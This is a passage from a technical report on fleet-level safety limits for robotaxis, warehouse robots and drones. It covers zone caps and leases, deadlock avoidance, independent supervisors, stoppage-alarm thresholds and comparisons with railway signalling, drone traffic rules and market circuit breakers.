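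Baumgart and Punnekkat also warn that STPA examines one command at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations of commands and exchanges of seemingly correct messages that end in deadlock. They propose adding a model of each machine's state. A simpler partial remedy is to include the total in the description of the case, as the second row does with its 20 stopped cars. Simonsen and Berby, of Norway's defence research institute, used a version of STPA extended to cover coordination to analyse missions with several drones. *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios* (Berger, Buysse and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the fleet manager's choice of routes can add significantly to the safety designed into each robot.

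Crowding can make a robot's own limits wrong. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a talk by the head of robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, includes a scenario in which 50 robots share a system designed for 20. The AI's response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any component failing. These figures are not measurements. In the extra 158 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.6 would come about half a metre closer together, so the robot would need that much more clear floor. The warehouse in the talk limits each zone to 40 robots.

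Designers also have to decide how often a fleet-level hazard may occur. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets a target of less than one uncontrolled crash of a single drone in 10 million hours, and a target 100 times stricter for collisions involving several drones, less than one in a billion hours.

### Requirements for a robot cloakroom

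*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for showing that a robot swarm is safe. A swarm is a group of robots whose overall behaviour emerges from simple local rules instead of a central plan. The paper points out that existing robot standards deal with robots individually. Its method has six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements, specifying the data, designing the behaviour, checking it and deploying it.

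Their example is a cloakroom at events with between 50 and 10,000 guests, where robots store and return jackets. The sample requirements include limits on the whole swarm:

- Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving.
- If communication fails in a tenth of the robots, the number stationary may rise by less than 10 per cent.
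- The swarm must work with up to four objects, counting both boxes and robots, per square metre.
- Fewer than five robots may ask a trained worker for help at once, and each worker monitors between 5 and 20 robots.

A shared space such as a doorway needs its own limit, set as a number of robots rather than a percentage of the swarm. In a swarm of 1,000, the first rule would allow 99 robots to stand still, and all of them could be in the same doorway. In a swarm of five, it would allow none, because one robot is already 20 per cent of the swarm.

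The team added a fleet-wide limit in a later paper, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024). No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it. The researchers tested five real robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random, looking for boxes and avoiding obstacles. In 200-second trials, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 73 seconds.

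This failure is unsurprising because the robots had no information about where the exit was, but it confirms that avoiding obstacles does not by itself keep an exit clear. A detailed simulation had predicted only 46 seconds, though the difference may be partly chance because there were just five real trials. The researchers suggest marking the exit with a radio beacon that robots would avoid, but they had not yet tried this.

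### Limits on robots per zone

To limit the number of robots in a zone, the fleet manager has to count both those inside and those it has already allowed to enter. Such a limit is useful partly because proofs that robots will keep making progress often depend on it. *Rules of the Road* (2020) describes a protocol for autonomous vehicles in which the vehicle that has waited longest goes first, and proves that every vehicle keeps making progress, but the proof applies only to sparse traffic.

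A zone's robot limit fails if the count leaves out other companies' robots. Two operators that each send at most 20 cars to a street with room for 20 can together send 40. The limit also doesn't control where robots stand within the zone, so a large zone can be well below its limit while one corner is jammed. Robots refused entry may block the street outside if they have no holding area.

Caps can improve service on a crowded floor. On the warehouse loop described earlier, cutting the fleet from 90 robots to 48 more than doubled the number passing each minute. Below that density, a cap does reduce the number of trips. A passenger whose destination is in a full zone has to wait or get out at the zone's edge, which does not help someone who cannot walk far. An operator could reserve a few places for such passengers.

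Another objection is that human drivers face no such caps, although a private car takes up as much road as a robotaxi. However, a failed server can stop 1,000 robotaxis at once, which it cannot do to private cars. This difference supports basing a cap on how many vehicles one cause can affect. Such a cap would be hard to justify for an operator with 15 cars. It would also apply to a company that dispatches human taxi drivers, since the attack on Yandex Taxi showed that one cause can affect many of their cars too.

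### Limits on stopped robots

A limit on stopped robots is harder to enforce because nobody can safely forbid a robot to stop. The only certain way to keep fewer than 20 robots stopped on a street is to allow fewer than 20 onto it. A less restrictive rule lets robots through freely until one gets stuck, then closes the street to the rest.

A stuck car's request for help is a better trigger for that closure than a time threshold, because the request comes at once and ordinary pick-ups don't cause it. Suppose three robotaxis enter a street each minute. If the fleet manager waits until a car has been stuck for 120 seconds, California's threshold for a stoppage event, six more will have entered. With a 20-second threshold only one more will have entered, but the street would also close whenever a passenger got in. At the dark junction described at the start, the first car's request would have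 closed the street before the second car arrived a minute later.

A car that loses its connection sends no request, so the fleet manager should treat it as stopped at its last known position until there is evidence otherwise.

### Areas that must stay clear

The limit on stationary robots should be zero at fire exits, kerb ramps and fire station entrances. This is the easiest fleet-level limit to enforce on board, since a robot needs only a map and its own position. If a robot has to cross such an area, it should enter only when there is room for it on the far side, as drivers do at a box junction. It could still break down while crossing, so some places should be closed to robots altogether.

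A temporary closure has to reach the robots by message. VDA 5050, a standard from the German car industry's association (VDA, 2026), covers messages between a fleet manager and mobile robots from different manufacturers. Version 3.0, announced in April 2026, is the first to account for robots that navigate freely. It lets the fleet manager mark a zone as blocked, and no robot may then enter it.

A robot inside a blocked zone must stop and report a critical error. If staff blocked off the area around a fire exit while a robot was crossing it, the robot would stay in the way. New zones take effect only when the fleet manager enables them, so it can move the robots out first. Some robots cannot process zones. They must declare this, and the fleet manager must then route them around the blocked zones.

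### Limits on rates and totals

A limit on the rate of entry keeps a zone from filling faster than the fleet manager can react. If ten robots a minute may enter and the manager's count of robots in the zone is 30 seconds out of date, the count is too low by at most five. But the manager still needs the count, because the number of robots in the zone also depends on how long they take to cross it. At ten a minute, a zone that takes four minutes to cross holds 40 robots on average, and if congestion doubles the crossing time it will hold 80.

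After an outage, how fast the operator restarts its robots should depend on how much help they will need. Suppose 1,000 cars are waiting to restart, one in five will ask for assistance, and 30 assistants can each answer one request a minute. The operator can then release 150 cars a minute. If every car will ask, it can release only 30 a minute, and the restart takes over half an hour. The operator may not know which case it faces, so it should start slowly and watch the queue of requests.

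Limits on total load cover electrical power, bandwidth and the weight on a floor. A meter at the depot can measure total power use, including lights and lifts, without relying on the fleet manager. But it detects an overload only once it has begun, so each charger should reserve its share of the power before it starts charging. Floor weight is harder to track because people may move pallets by hand, which makes the fleet manager's total wrong until someone corrects it.

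### Fleet size and the help available

The earlier queue model gives the number of cars at which a queue for remote assistance forms. A stricter test is to suppose that every car asks at the same moment. If c assistants take S minutes per answer and no car may wait longer than W minutes for its answer to be complete, the fleet can have at most

N = cW/S

cars. With 30 assistants, one minute per answer and a five-minute limit, that is 150 cars. In a fleet with Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per assistant, one-minute answers would leave the last car waiting 43 minutes. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, which adds that the rule has since been loosened. At that ratio the last answer would come after three minutes, but a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000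 operators on duty.

The assistants also need the authority to do what a stopped car needs. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. When a car needs moving, c is therefore the size of that team, or the number of field crews if the car cannot move at all.

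This test would be far too strict for a whole national fleet, since a power cut in San Francisco does not make cars in Phoenix request help. It makes more sense to limit the number of cars that one cause can affect, such as those in a district supplied by one substation. The operator can also change the limit during the day, withdrawing cars when a storm approaches and sending them back afterwards.

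The cloakroom rule allows fewer than five robots to ask for help at once. Software can enforce it by blocking the fifth robot's request, but that robot still needs help. To reduce the need itself, the operator has to use fewer robots or give them a way to carry on safely without an answer.

### Staged updates and mixed software versions

The failure of a shared cloud service or power supply can affect every robot in an area, but a software fault affects only the robots that run the faulty version. An operator can therefore limit the share of the fleet that receives an update at first. For example, 1 per cent of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recalls is about 45 cars. If a new fault stops each car once every 100 days on average, there is a 96 per cent chance that it will stop at least one of the 45 within a week.

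Staged updates are much worse at revealing fleet-level hazards. If a change made cars request confirmation too often, 45 cars would still send too few requests to overwhelm the remote assistants. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked while its fleet was small. Before each larger stage, the operator should scale its measurements up to the full fleet and test the result in a simulated blackout.

The risk of blocked streets also depends on where the updated cars are. A fault that stops them may close a district's streets if they are all in that district, but it leaves only a few stalled in each street if they make up a tenth of the cars in every district. By the earlier road-blocking formula, a tenth as many stalled cars create only about a hundredth of the risk on a two-lane road, as long as that risk is small.

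An operator could go further and keep two versions in use permanently, with a rule that neither runs in more than half the cars in any district. A fault in one version would then stop at most half the cars. But the two versions probably share maps, sensors and servers, so many faults would still affect both. Managing two versions also adds complexity. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem detected was in the part that managed the two versions. If one version had a known safety defect, the rule would also keep that defect in half the cars. An urgent repair should therefore go to every car quickly, even though this temporarily gives them all the same software.

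### How a zone lease works

A zone lease is a time-limited permission to occupy an area. It turns a limit on the number of robots in a zone into something each robot's safety layer can check. VDA 5050 provides the messages for this, though not the limit itself. With a limit of K robots, a lease works as follows:

1. A robot asks for a lease while it is still far enough away to stop before the zone.
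2. The central service counts the places already taken. If there are fewer than K, it issues a lease with an expiry time. Otherwise the robot joins a queue.
3. The robot's safety layer checks the lease at the boundary. Without a valid one it brakes, whatever the AI model commands.
4. Inside the zone, the robot renews the lease before it runs out.
5. The robot may leave at any time. Once it is completely outside, it reports this and the service frees the place.

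The safety layer needs an accurate clock, the robot's position and proof that the service issued the lease, such as a digital signature. It does not need a count of the other robots in the zone. If the service never issues more than K leases at a time and never frees a place too early, the zone never holds more than K robots.

When a lease expires, the robot that held it is no longer allowed to enter, but it may have broken down inside. The service therefore has to treat the place as taken until it has evidence that the robot has left. A similar problem arises in VDA 5050 when a person takes over a robot's steering, because the robot then deletes its zone permissions even if it is standing in a zone that requires one. The standard suggests that the fleet manager keep tracking the robot's position, since a service that counted only permissions would let in one robot too many.

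### When every lease expires at once

The main weakness of leases is that they create a new common cause of failure. If the central service goes down, no robot can renew its lease, and a rule meant to prevent jams could stop every robot inside a controlled zone. Under VDA 5050, a robot whose lease runs out inside a zone stops and reports an error unless the zone's settings specify otherwise. That makes sense if the zone protects people, but in a zone meant to prevent crowding, it leaves robots stopped where they do the most harm.

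Suppose 600 robots hold ten-minute leases. If they all renew on the hour and every ten minutes after it, an outage that begins at 9:59 stops all 600 at ten o'clock. If each robot instead renews at its own time, whenever five minutes are left, an outage shorter than five minutes stops none of them. In a longer outage, this staggered expiry only gives the operator more time, because about 120 robots stop each minute after the fifth until all 600 have stopped.

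Robots therefore also need a better fallback than stopping. VDA 5050 lets a robot either continue along its route or carry out a planned evacuation of the zone. A robotaxi could receive a nearby place to pull over with each lease and store it on board in case the connection fails. Each place should be assigned to only one car at a time. If a street has 20 robotaxis but only eight places to pull over nearby, an outage could leave 12 cars looking for space, so a shortage of places is another reason to lower K.

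Under these rules, robots leave the controlled zones during an outage and no others can enter. The roads stay open, but customers in those zones lose service, and robots outside still need room to wait. Operators can reduce these problems by requiring leases only in places that a few robots could block, such as tunnels and narrow streets.

### Two robots in one corridor

A robot can leave a controlled zone at any time only if it has somewhere to go. When the way out leads through another controlled zone, leases can cause a deadlock.

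A corridor might have a west zone and an east zone, each with room for one robot. Robot A needs to cross from west to east, and robot B from east to west. If the service lets A into the west zone and B into the east zone, it stays within both limits, but neither robot can move forward.

The Banker's algorithm, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, prevents such deadlocks. Before granting a robot's request for a zone, the service checks whether all the robots could still finish in some order if each asked for every zone it might need. Similarly, a cautious banker makes a loan only if enough money remains for customers to finish their projects in some order, with each repayment available to the next customer.

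| Request | Zones free if granted | Can both robots finish? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for the west zone | East | Yes, A first and then B | Grant |
| B asks for the east zone | None | No, each needs the other's zone | Wait |
| A asks for the east zone | None until A moves on | Yes, A can leave and then B can cross | Grant |
| A has left and B asks for the east zone | West | Yes | Grant |

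B has to wait even though the zone in front of it is empty, and it must wait to one side so that A can get out. The rule may look needlessly cautious to someone watching.

The banker's algorithm sometimes rejects a state from which every robot could finish its route. Suppose three zones form a ring. Robot A is in the first and has to pass through the second and third, while robot B is in the third and has to pass through the first and second. The algorithm counts this as unsafe because neither robot could hold all its zones at once. But A can move into the second zone, which frees the first for B, and both get through. *Modified Banker's algorithm for scheduling in multi-AGV systems*, by Kalinovčić, Petrović and colleagues, adapts the algorithm to automated guided vehicles (AGVs), the carriers used in factories and warehouses, and allows some of the states that the original rejects.

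An operator can also do nothing to prevent deadlocks and send someone to fix them when they happen, an approach known as the ostrich algorithm. That may be reasonable in a small warehouse where deadlocks happen once a month, but it is a bad choice for a street that ambulances use.

### What Reveliotis and others proved

Reveliotis (2000), in *Conflict resolution in AGV systems*, listed three ways factories then kept guided vehicles apart. They separated the vehicles' paths, had vehicles back up or take another route when they sensed a collision coming, or planned every route in advance with fixed timings. Such plans work only while every vehicle keeps to schedule.

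He and other researchers looked for rules that would work regardless of timing. Roszkowska and Reveliotis studied the condition that every vehicle must always be able to reach every location, in *On the liveness of guidepath-based, zone-controlled dynamically routed, closed traffic systems*. The ideal rule would refuse only moves that make a deadlock inevitable. *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets* (2024) contrasts this with simpler preventive rules, which may also block harmless moves.

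The difficulty of applying the ideal rule depends on how many vehicles a zone can hold. *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems* explains that for broad classes of systems, deciding whether a state is safe is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. But if every zone can hold at least two vehicles, looking one move ahead is enough. Where zones hold only one, as in the corridor, a controller can keep to a smaller set of states that it can check quickly. Reveliotis describes such a set in *Assessing and restoring "traffic-state order"* and reports that it still leaves the vehicles a lot of freedom.

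*OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the one-move rule to protect a warehouse from its own planning software. Four one-way aisles around a block, each with room for two vehicles, can lock up when eight vehicles fill them. If the front vehicle in each aisle needs to turn into the next, none can move, even though no aisle is over its limit. Before admitting a vehicle that would fill an aisle, the OpenRing guard finds the next aisle on the front vehicle's route. If that aisle is full, the guard does the same for the front vehicle there, and so on. If the chain leads back to the first aisle, the guard refuses the move. It checks route changes in the same way.

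With three common planners, which also fixed the order in which vehicles passed each crossing, 80 of 126 simulated runs deadlocked. None did with the guard and a rule that drops the planned order after ten seconds without a move at a crossing. The guarantee holds even if the planner makes the worst possible proposals or shuts down.

If vehicles may stop at any moment, guaranteeing that none is ever left standing in a crossing limits traffic, because an aisle cannot accept more vehicles than it has room to hold. Lin and colleagues proved that the aisle's flow is at most B/T, where B is the number of stopped vehicles it can hold and T is the time needed to drive through it. In their simplest model, a lane without this guarantee could carry one vehicle per step, where a step is the time a vehicle takes to move forward one place. With the guarantee, it carries B/(B + 1 + ω) vehicles per step,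 where ω is the number of steps it takes for information about a free place to reach the vehicles behind.

| Places per aisle (B) | Flow with instant news | Flow with news one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |

The guard reduces flow most in short aisles, and slow messages increase the loss. But a planner that relies on perfect timing rarely achieves its theoretical flow. In more realistic simulations, OpenRing delivered 49 vehicles a minute, and the same planner without the guard delivered 46. When many vehicles stopped unexpectedly and position data arrived late, the rates were 41 and 34. The unguarded planner sometimes deadlocked and the guarded one never did, so the claim that conservative limits strand robots is mostly wrong for warehouses like these.

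The proof assumes that every stopped vehicle eventually moves again and that none breaks down inside a crossing. It also assumes that a coordinator keeps the count of places. If the coordinator fails, no vehicle can get permission to enter the next aisle, so traffic on the floor stops.

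## A supervisor independent of the fleet's own control system

A limit on the number of robots in a street works only if something counts them. The fleet manager has most of the data, but it also dispatches the robots, so a single fault in it can send too many into a street and also prevent the overcrowding from being detected. An independent supervisor is a separate system that monitors the whole fleet and can restrict it without relying on the AI model or fleet manager that directs it. No robotaxi company appears to have published a complete design for one, although railways, aviation and warehouses already use most of the components.

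### What the supervisor reads and commands

Every few seconds, each robot would report its position, how long it has stood still, whether it has asked for help, and how much power and bandwidth it is using. The supervisor would add up the reports and compare the totals with the fleet-level limits.

| Reading | Test | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in a zone or already allowed to enter it | The total has reached the cap | Refuse further entry |
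| Stop durations and help requests | A robot is stuck in a narrow street | Divert the robots heading there |
| Stoppages across a district | Far more than usual for the hour | Close the district and disperse the robots in it |
| Power drawn at a depot | The total is close to the connection's limit | Make further chargers wait |
| Queue for remote assistance | The queue is short again | Release the waiting robots in order |

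The supervisor refuses entry by withholding a zone lease, and the robot's own safety layer enforces the refusal. The supervisor also notifies the fleet manager, which would otherwise keep sending robots to the closed boundary. In normal operation, the supervisor should rarely have to correct the fleet manager. If the fleet manager caps a street at 16 robots and the supervisor caps it at 20, the supervisor acts only when the fleet manager has failed to enforce its own cap.

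Dispersing robots takes more planning than refusing them. If 40 cars receive only an order to leave, most will take the same way out and fill the next street. The supervisor therefore has to give each car a route and a place to wait. When it releases the cars, it should start with those that have a clear way out. Researchers have paid little attention to the release step. Ogorelysheva and colleagues, for example, gave their warehouse dead zones no end time and left the return of the isolated robots to later work.

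### Why "stop everything" is a dangerous default

An emergency stop, the obvious command to give a supervisor, works well on one machine but can leave a fleet blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. Suppose 400 robotaxis are driving in a district and, at any moment, 5 per cent of them are in a junction, on a tram track or outside a fire station. Stopping them all leaves about 20 cars in those places. If the cars cannot restart by themselves, ten field crews that need 20 minutes per car will take 40 minutes to move them.

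The supervisor will also raise false alarms. If it stopped every car each time, it would become a common cause of failure, because the stopped cars would create the kind of jam it is meant to prevent. Keeping new cars out of a district for ten minutes would only make some passengers walk farther.

Stopping at once is right when movement is the danger, for example if an update makes cars fail to detect pedestrians or an intruder is sending them commands. Even then, the supervisor can often limit the stop order to one software version and let cars that still perceive the road correctly pull over first.

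### Four kinds of independence

A supervisor can be separate from some parts of the fleet's control system and still share others with it.

| Failure | What the supervisor must be independent of |
|---|---|
| The AI planner sends 60 robots to an aisle with room for 40 | The AI model |
| The fleet manager loses track of robots that have stopped | The fleet manager's code and data |
| A data centre or mobile network fails | The fleet's network and cloud provider |
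| Managers keep the service running through a surge of stoppages | The operator as an organisation |

Independence from the AI model is the easiest kind to achieve. A short program with fixed limits can run beside the planner and block the forty-first robot, regardless of the planner's reasoning. A second copy of the planning model would be a poor substitute because it may make the same mistakes. In the experiments with agent teams, groups of identical models tested their finished work less often than a single agent did.

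A supervisor that runs independent code also needs independent data. Suppose a fault makes the fleet manager drop from its list every robot that has stood still for ten minutes. The count then falls as the jam grows, and a supervisor that reads the same list will wrongly register the street as emptying. It could instead use reports sent directly from the robots, or a camera at the entrance to the zone. When two counts disagree, it is safer to use the higher one.

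A separate network matters most in an outage like the one experts suspect in Wuhan. A supervisor on the same network would also have lost contact with the cars. One with its own servers and a second radio link to each car might have been able to send them a command to pull over. Without the second link, it could still have given the police each car's last known position. Buying services from two companies does not guarantee this separation, because both radio links may use the same mast and both data centres the same power supply.

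Organisational independence concerns who decides to act. In San Francisco, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests for help surged. It has since added an alert, but its own staff still decide whether to suspend service. An outside body would lose no fares by acting early. For the same reason, it might close streets too readily, so operators need a way to challenge the limits it sets.

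Some failures get past all four kinds. If someone jams satellite positioning, every robot may report a false position to both the fleet manager and the supervisor. Only a different kind of sensor, such as a roadside camera, would reveal the error.

### How many stoppages should raise the alarm

If a district normally averages three stoppages every ten minutes, and they are independent, the chance of exactly k in one ten-minute window is e⁻³ × 3ᵏ/k!. The chance of 12 or more is therefore about 0.00007. A day contains 144 such windows, so an alarm set at 12 would go off by chance about once in 97 days.

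A supervisor that waits for the end of each window reacts slowly, because a surge may begin just after a window opens. A rolling count of the last ten minutes reacts sooner, but it makes chance clusters of stoppages more likely to reach the threshold. The table compares three thresholds. The last two columns show how each performs if stoppages suddenly rise tenfold, to three a minute, or more mildly, to ten per window.

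| Alarm at | False alarms, separate windows | False alarms, rolling count | Time to detect a tenfold rise, rolling count | Chance that one window detects a mild rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | every 14 hours | every 4 hours | 1.9 minutes | 78% |
| 10 | every 6 days | every 29 hours | 2.6 minutes | 54% |
| 12 | every 97 days | every 2 weeks | 3.3 minutes | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 12 to 8 detects a severe surge only about a minute and a half sooner, because the count passes both numbers quickly. The lower threshold is much better at detecting a mild rise, but whether it is worth using depends on what the alarm triggers. With a rolling count and a threshold of 8, refusing entry for ten minutes after each false alarm would close the district to new robots about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent at a threshold of 10. A sensible design might refuse entry at 10 and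 start dispersing robots only at 12 or more.

If the supervisor counts California's 120-second stoppage events instead of help requests, every detection time is two minutes longer.

The normal rate also has to match the time of day. If rush hour brings six stoppages per window instead of three, 2 per cent of separate windows will contain 12 or more, causing a false alarm about every eight hours of rush hour. Real stoppages also cluster, because one badly parked van can hold up several robots. Operators should therefore check the thresholds against their own records. Across a city with 50 districts like the one in the example, even separate windows and a threshold of 12 would produce a false alarm about every two days.

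### When the supervisor itself fails

A supervisor adds a single point of failure. How serious this is depends mainly on what the robots do when its messages stop. Each robot's safety layer could check for a signed message from the supervisor at regular intervals. After a minute without one, the robot would leave the controlled zones and stay out, as it does when it cannot renew a zone lease. The fleet would carry on as before everywhere else.

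A second copy of the supervisor can take over from a failed one. If each copy is down 0.1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both would be down at once for about 30 seconds a year. If a tenth of that downtime had a shared cause, the figure would rise to about 53 minutes.

Two copies can also lose contact while both are still running, and each might then assign the last place in the same street, to different robots. Limiting each copy to ten of the 20 places prevents this, but one copy will sometimes refuse a robot while the other still has places free.

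A supervisor that keeps running with a wrong count is harder to deal with. If the count is too low, the fleet manager's stricter cap still offers some protection. If it is too high, the street closes for no reason until someone checks the count.

### Railway signalling

Railways have long separated planning from permission. A dispatcher or planning program requests a route for a train. A separate system, the interlocking, refuses the request unless the points are locked and no conflicting route is set. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre can then radio the train a movement authority, permission to travel as far as a stated point. A computer on the train applies the brakes if the driver would otherwise pass that point. A zone lease works much the same way.

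In much of Europe, the company that manages the track runs the signalling, and other companies run the trains. The supervisor therefore has its own software, radio network and management.

Signalling failures have stopped trains needlessly and let them run unsafely. In October 2022, saboteurs cut cables at two sites in Germany and disabled the train radio, stopping rail traffic across the north of the country for about three hours. In October 2017, a signalling computer on the Cambrian line in Wales restarted and stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, although the signallers' screens still showed the limits as active. One train approached a level crossing at 80 kilometres per hour where the limit was 30. A fleet supervisor could guard against this mismatch by displaying the limits that the robots report back rather than those recorded as sent.

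Railways prepare staff for such days in detail. ERA's *Leitfaden Betriebsführung ETCS* (2023), a 302-page operating guide, has a chapter on faults, failures and fallback levels. But stopping is a safer fallback for trains than for robotaxis, because signals hold back the next train, and no equivalent system holds back the traffic behind a robotaxi stopped in a lane.

### Drone traffic services

Drones from competing companies share the same airspace, which makes them a closer match for robots on a street. The European Union's rules for managed drone airspace, called U-space, have applied since January 2023. In a U-space area, operators must use a certified service provider, which authorises a flight only if its planned path does not conflict with flights already authorised. Providers must exchange data, so rival companies work from the same information. Few U-space areas opened in the first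 years, and there is little record yet of how the system fails.

The United States is still writing its rules. The proposed Part 108 would let drones routinely fly beyond their operator's sight. By law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule went to White House review in July and was still there on 3 December. The companion Part 146 covers the companies that would supply traffic data. They would need FAA certification, plus authorisation for each service, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. These services include strategic deconfliction, which separates flights before take-off, and conformance monitoring, which checks that each drone keeps to its plan. The FAA's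 reason for regulating these companies, quoted in CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, is that flying out of sight depends on reliable data.

The proposal does not guarantee that the supervisor is independent of the operator. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* describes connection to a data service provider as mandatory, but NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, explains that operators may supply the services themselves if they go through the same approval. A large delivery company could therefore supervise its own drones.

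A traffic service also cannot keep drones away from aircraft it has no data on. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions such as flight near airports. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

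Obstacles missing from the map cause similar trouble. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. Checking their routes against each other would not have revealed the crane. A rule that stops all other drones from flying a route once one has gone down there might have saved the second, if there was enough time between the collisions.

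### Stock-exchange circuit breakers

Stock exchanges directly supervise the market as a whole. In the United States, they pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, under rules approved by the market regulator. They did so four times in March 2020.

China's regulator suspended its stock-market circuit breaker within a week of introducing it in January 2016, after the market had closed early on two of the first four trading days. A 5 per cent fall triggered a 15-minute pause, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. Critics argued that traders rushed to sell before the second limit shut them out, which pushed prices towards it. Robotaxi operators could respond to a cap on the number of cars in a street in the same way, by hurrying cars in when the street is nearly full. A supervisor can discourage this by granting places only to cars that are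 close to the street and have a trip there.

### What VDA 5050 and Open-RMF provide

A supervisor could watch a warehouse fleet that uses VDA 5050 fairly easily, but the standard gives it no authority to command the robots. Each robot publishes its status through a message broker, a server that passes messages to authorised subscribers, and the supervisor could be one of those subscribers. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) also lets robots that choose their own paths share them in advance, so the supervisor could count the robots heading for an aisle before they arrive. But the standard allows only the fleet manager to change or distribute zones. The supervisor would therefore have to sit between the fleet manager and the robots and pass on permissions only when its own count allowed. If it failed there, it could cut the whole fleet off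 from its manager.

Several features of VDA 5050 would suit a supervisor. A robot that loses its connection continues its order only to the last point the fleet manager has released, as a train runs only to the end of its movement authority. A fleet manager that revokes a robot's permission to be in a zone must treat the permission as still in use until the robot confirms the change. Robots also report which set of zones they are using. This kind of confirmation was missing on the Cambrian line.

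VDA 5050 also excludes safety requirements, cybersecurity and the logic for resolving deadlocks, and KIT's *What is the VDA 5050?* stresses that robots must meet local safety standards separately. Orders travel on a best-effort basis, so some may never arrive. *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, by Wagner, Toenning and colleagues, points out that the standard has no built-in way for a person to drive a stuck robot remotely. Suppliers add this separately for each kind of robot, and a supervisor may have to read help requests in several formats.

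Open-RMF is open-source software for buildings where robots from several suppliers share corridors, doors and lifts. A program called a fleet adapter connects each supplier's fleet manager to a common traffic schedule. When two planned routes conflict, the adapters negotiate a change. A developer in *Vda5050*, an Open Robotics forum discussion, expects that some fleet managers will eventually do the scheduling and negotiation themselves, without an adapter. This would simplify the system but also remove a piece of code that is separate from the fleet manager. Either way, Open-RMF depends on the fleets' cooperation and cannot restrain a robot whose fleet manager does not follow the schedule.

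### Whether fleet software counts as a safety function

In machinery standards, a safety function is a function whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury, and engineers have to show that it is reliable enough. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, sets a minimum performance level for each safety function. The 2020 edition listed 27 of them, according to TÜV Rheinland (2021), and required level d for one of the braking functions. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

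ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) leaves the position of fleet software unclear. The scope given by ISO (2023) can cover a truck's control system even when it is separate from the truck. But the requirements have headings such as braking, speed control, steering and the detection of people, and no heading names the fleet manager. A draft revision, DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), has separate sections on loss of communication, on how trucks behave during building alarms, and on a stop function with an external interface. That interface might give a supervisor a recognised way to send trucks a stop command, but no other command, and stopping is the one it should use least.

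The American R15.08 series deals with fleets more directly. According to ANSI, Part 1 covers the robot, Part 2 covers its installation, including robots that work as a fleet, and Part 3, new in 2026, sets out the user's duties. The series' coverage of fleets does not by itself make fleet software a safety function. At least one manufacturer's robot manual, available on ManualsLib, warns that its software-based collision avoidance is "not safety rated" and makes the customer responsible for physical protection.

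Whether a zone cap must meet a performance level should depend on what the site uses it for. If the cap only prevents delays, ordinary software is good enough. If the site's risk assessment relies on the cap to keep a fire exit clear, the cap protects people and should meet a performance level. Engineers who check only ISO 3691-4 may never consider this distinction. Cristal Standards (2026), a consultancy, traces many gaps in safety assessments to the use of that standard without the broader risk assessment in ISO 12100, and lists interactions between vehicles among the hazards that require the broader assessment.

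Engineers have assigned safety requirements to equipment outside the vehicle. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) describes a depot where fixed sensors and computers guide driverless delivery vehicles between loading, washing and charging. It identifies eight hazardous events, derives six safety goals and divides them between the vehicles and the infrastructure. Uncontrolled driving at high speed led to the strictest requirements. At controlled low speeds, ordinary quality management was enough for most goals, which suggests that a supervisor for slow robots could be much cheaper to certify than one for road vehicles.

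### Several operators on one street

Fleets from different companies can be hard to combine, even when only two robots meet. According to the manual on ManualsLib, two of the manufacturer's robots misjudge the distance between them when they approach head-on, because each robot's laser scans into the slot that holds the other's laser. The manual therefore requires robots in the same space to share a fleet manager. Competing robotaxi companies will not share a fleet manager, but they could share a supervisor that only counts places.

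Suppose two operators each want six places on average in a street with room for 20, and their demand varies independently. If each has a fixed share of ten, at least one will want more than its share about 8 per cent of the time. If they share all 20 places, their combined demand will exceed 20 only about 1 per cent of the time.

A pool lets one company take places early to keep its rival out. Short leases make this harder, as does a limit of, say, 14 places per company. The supervisor also needs to account for vehicles that never report to it. A camera could count private cars and delivery vans, or the supervisor could keep some places free for them. In an emergency, the city could close the street to every operator with one message, as emergency geofencing is meant to do.

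### Attackers, delays and trade secrets

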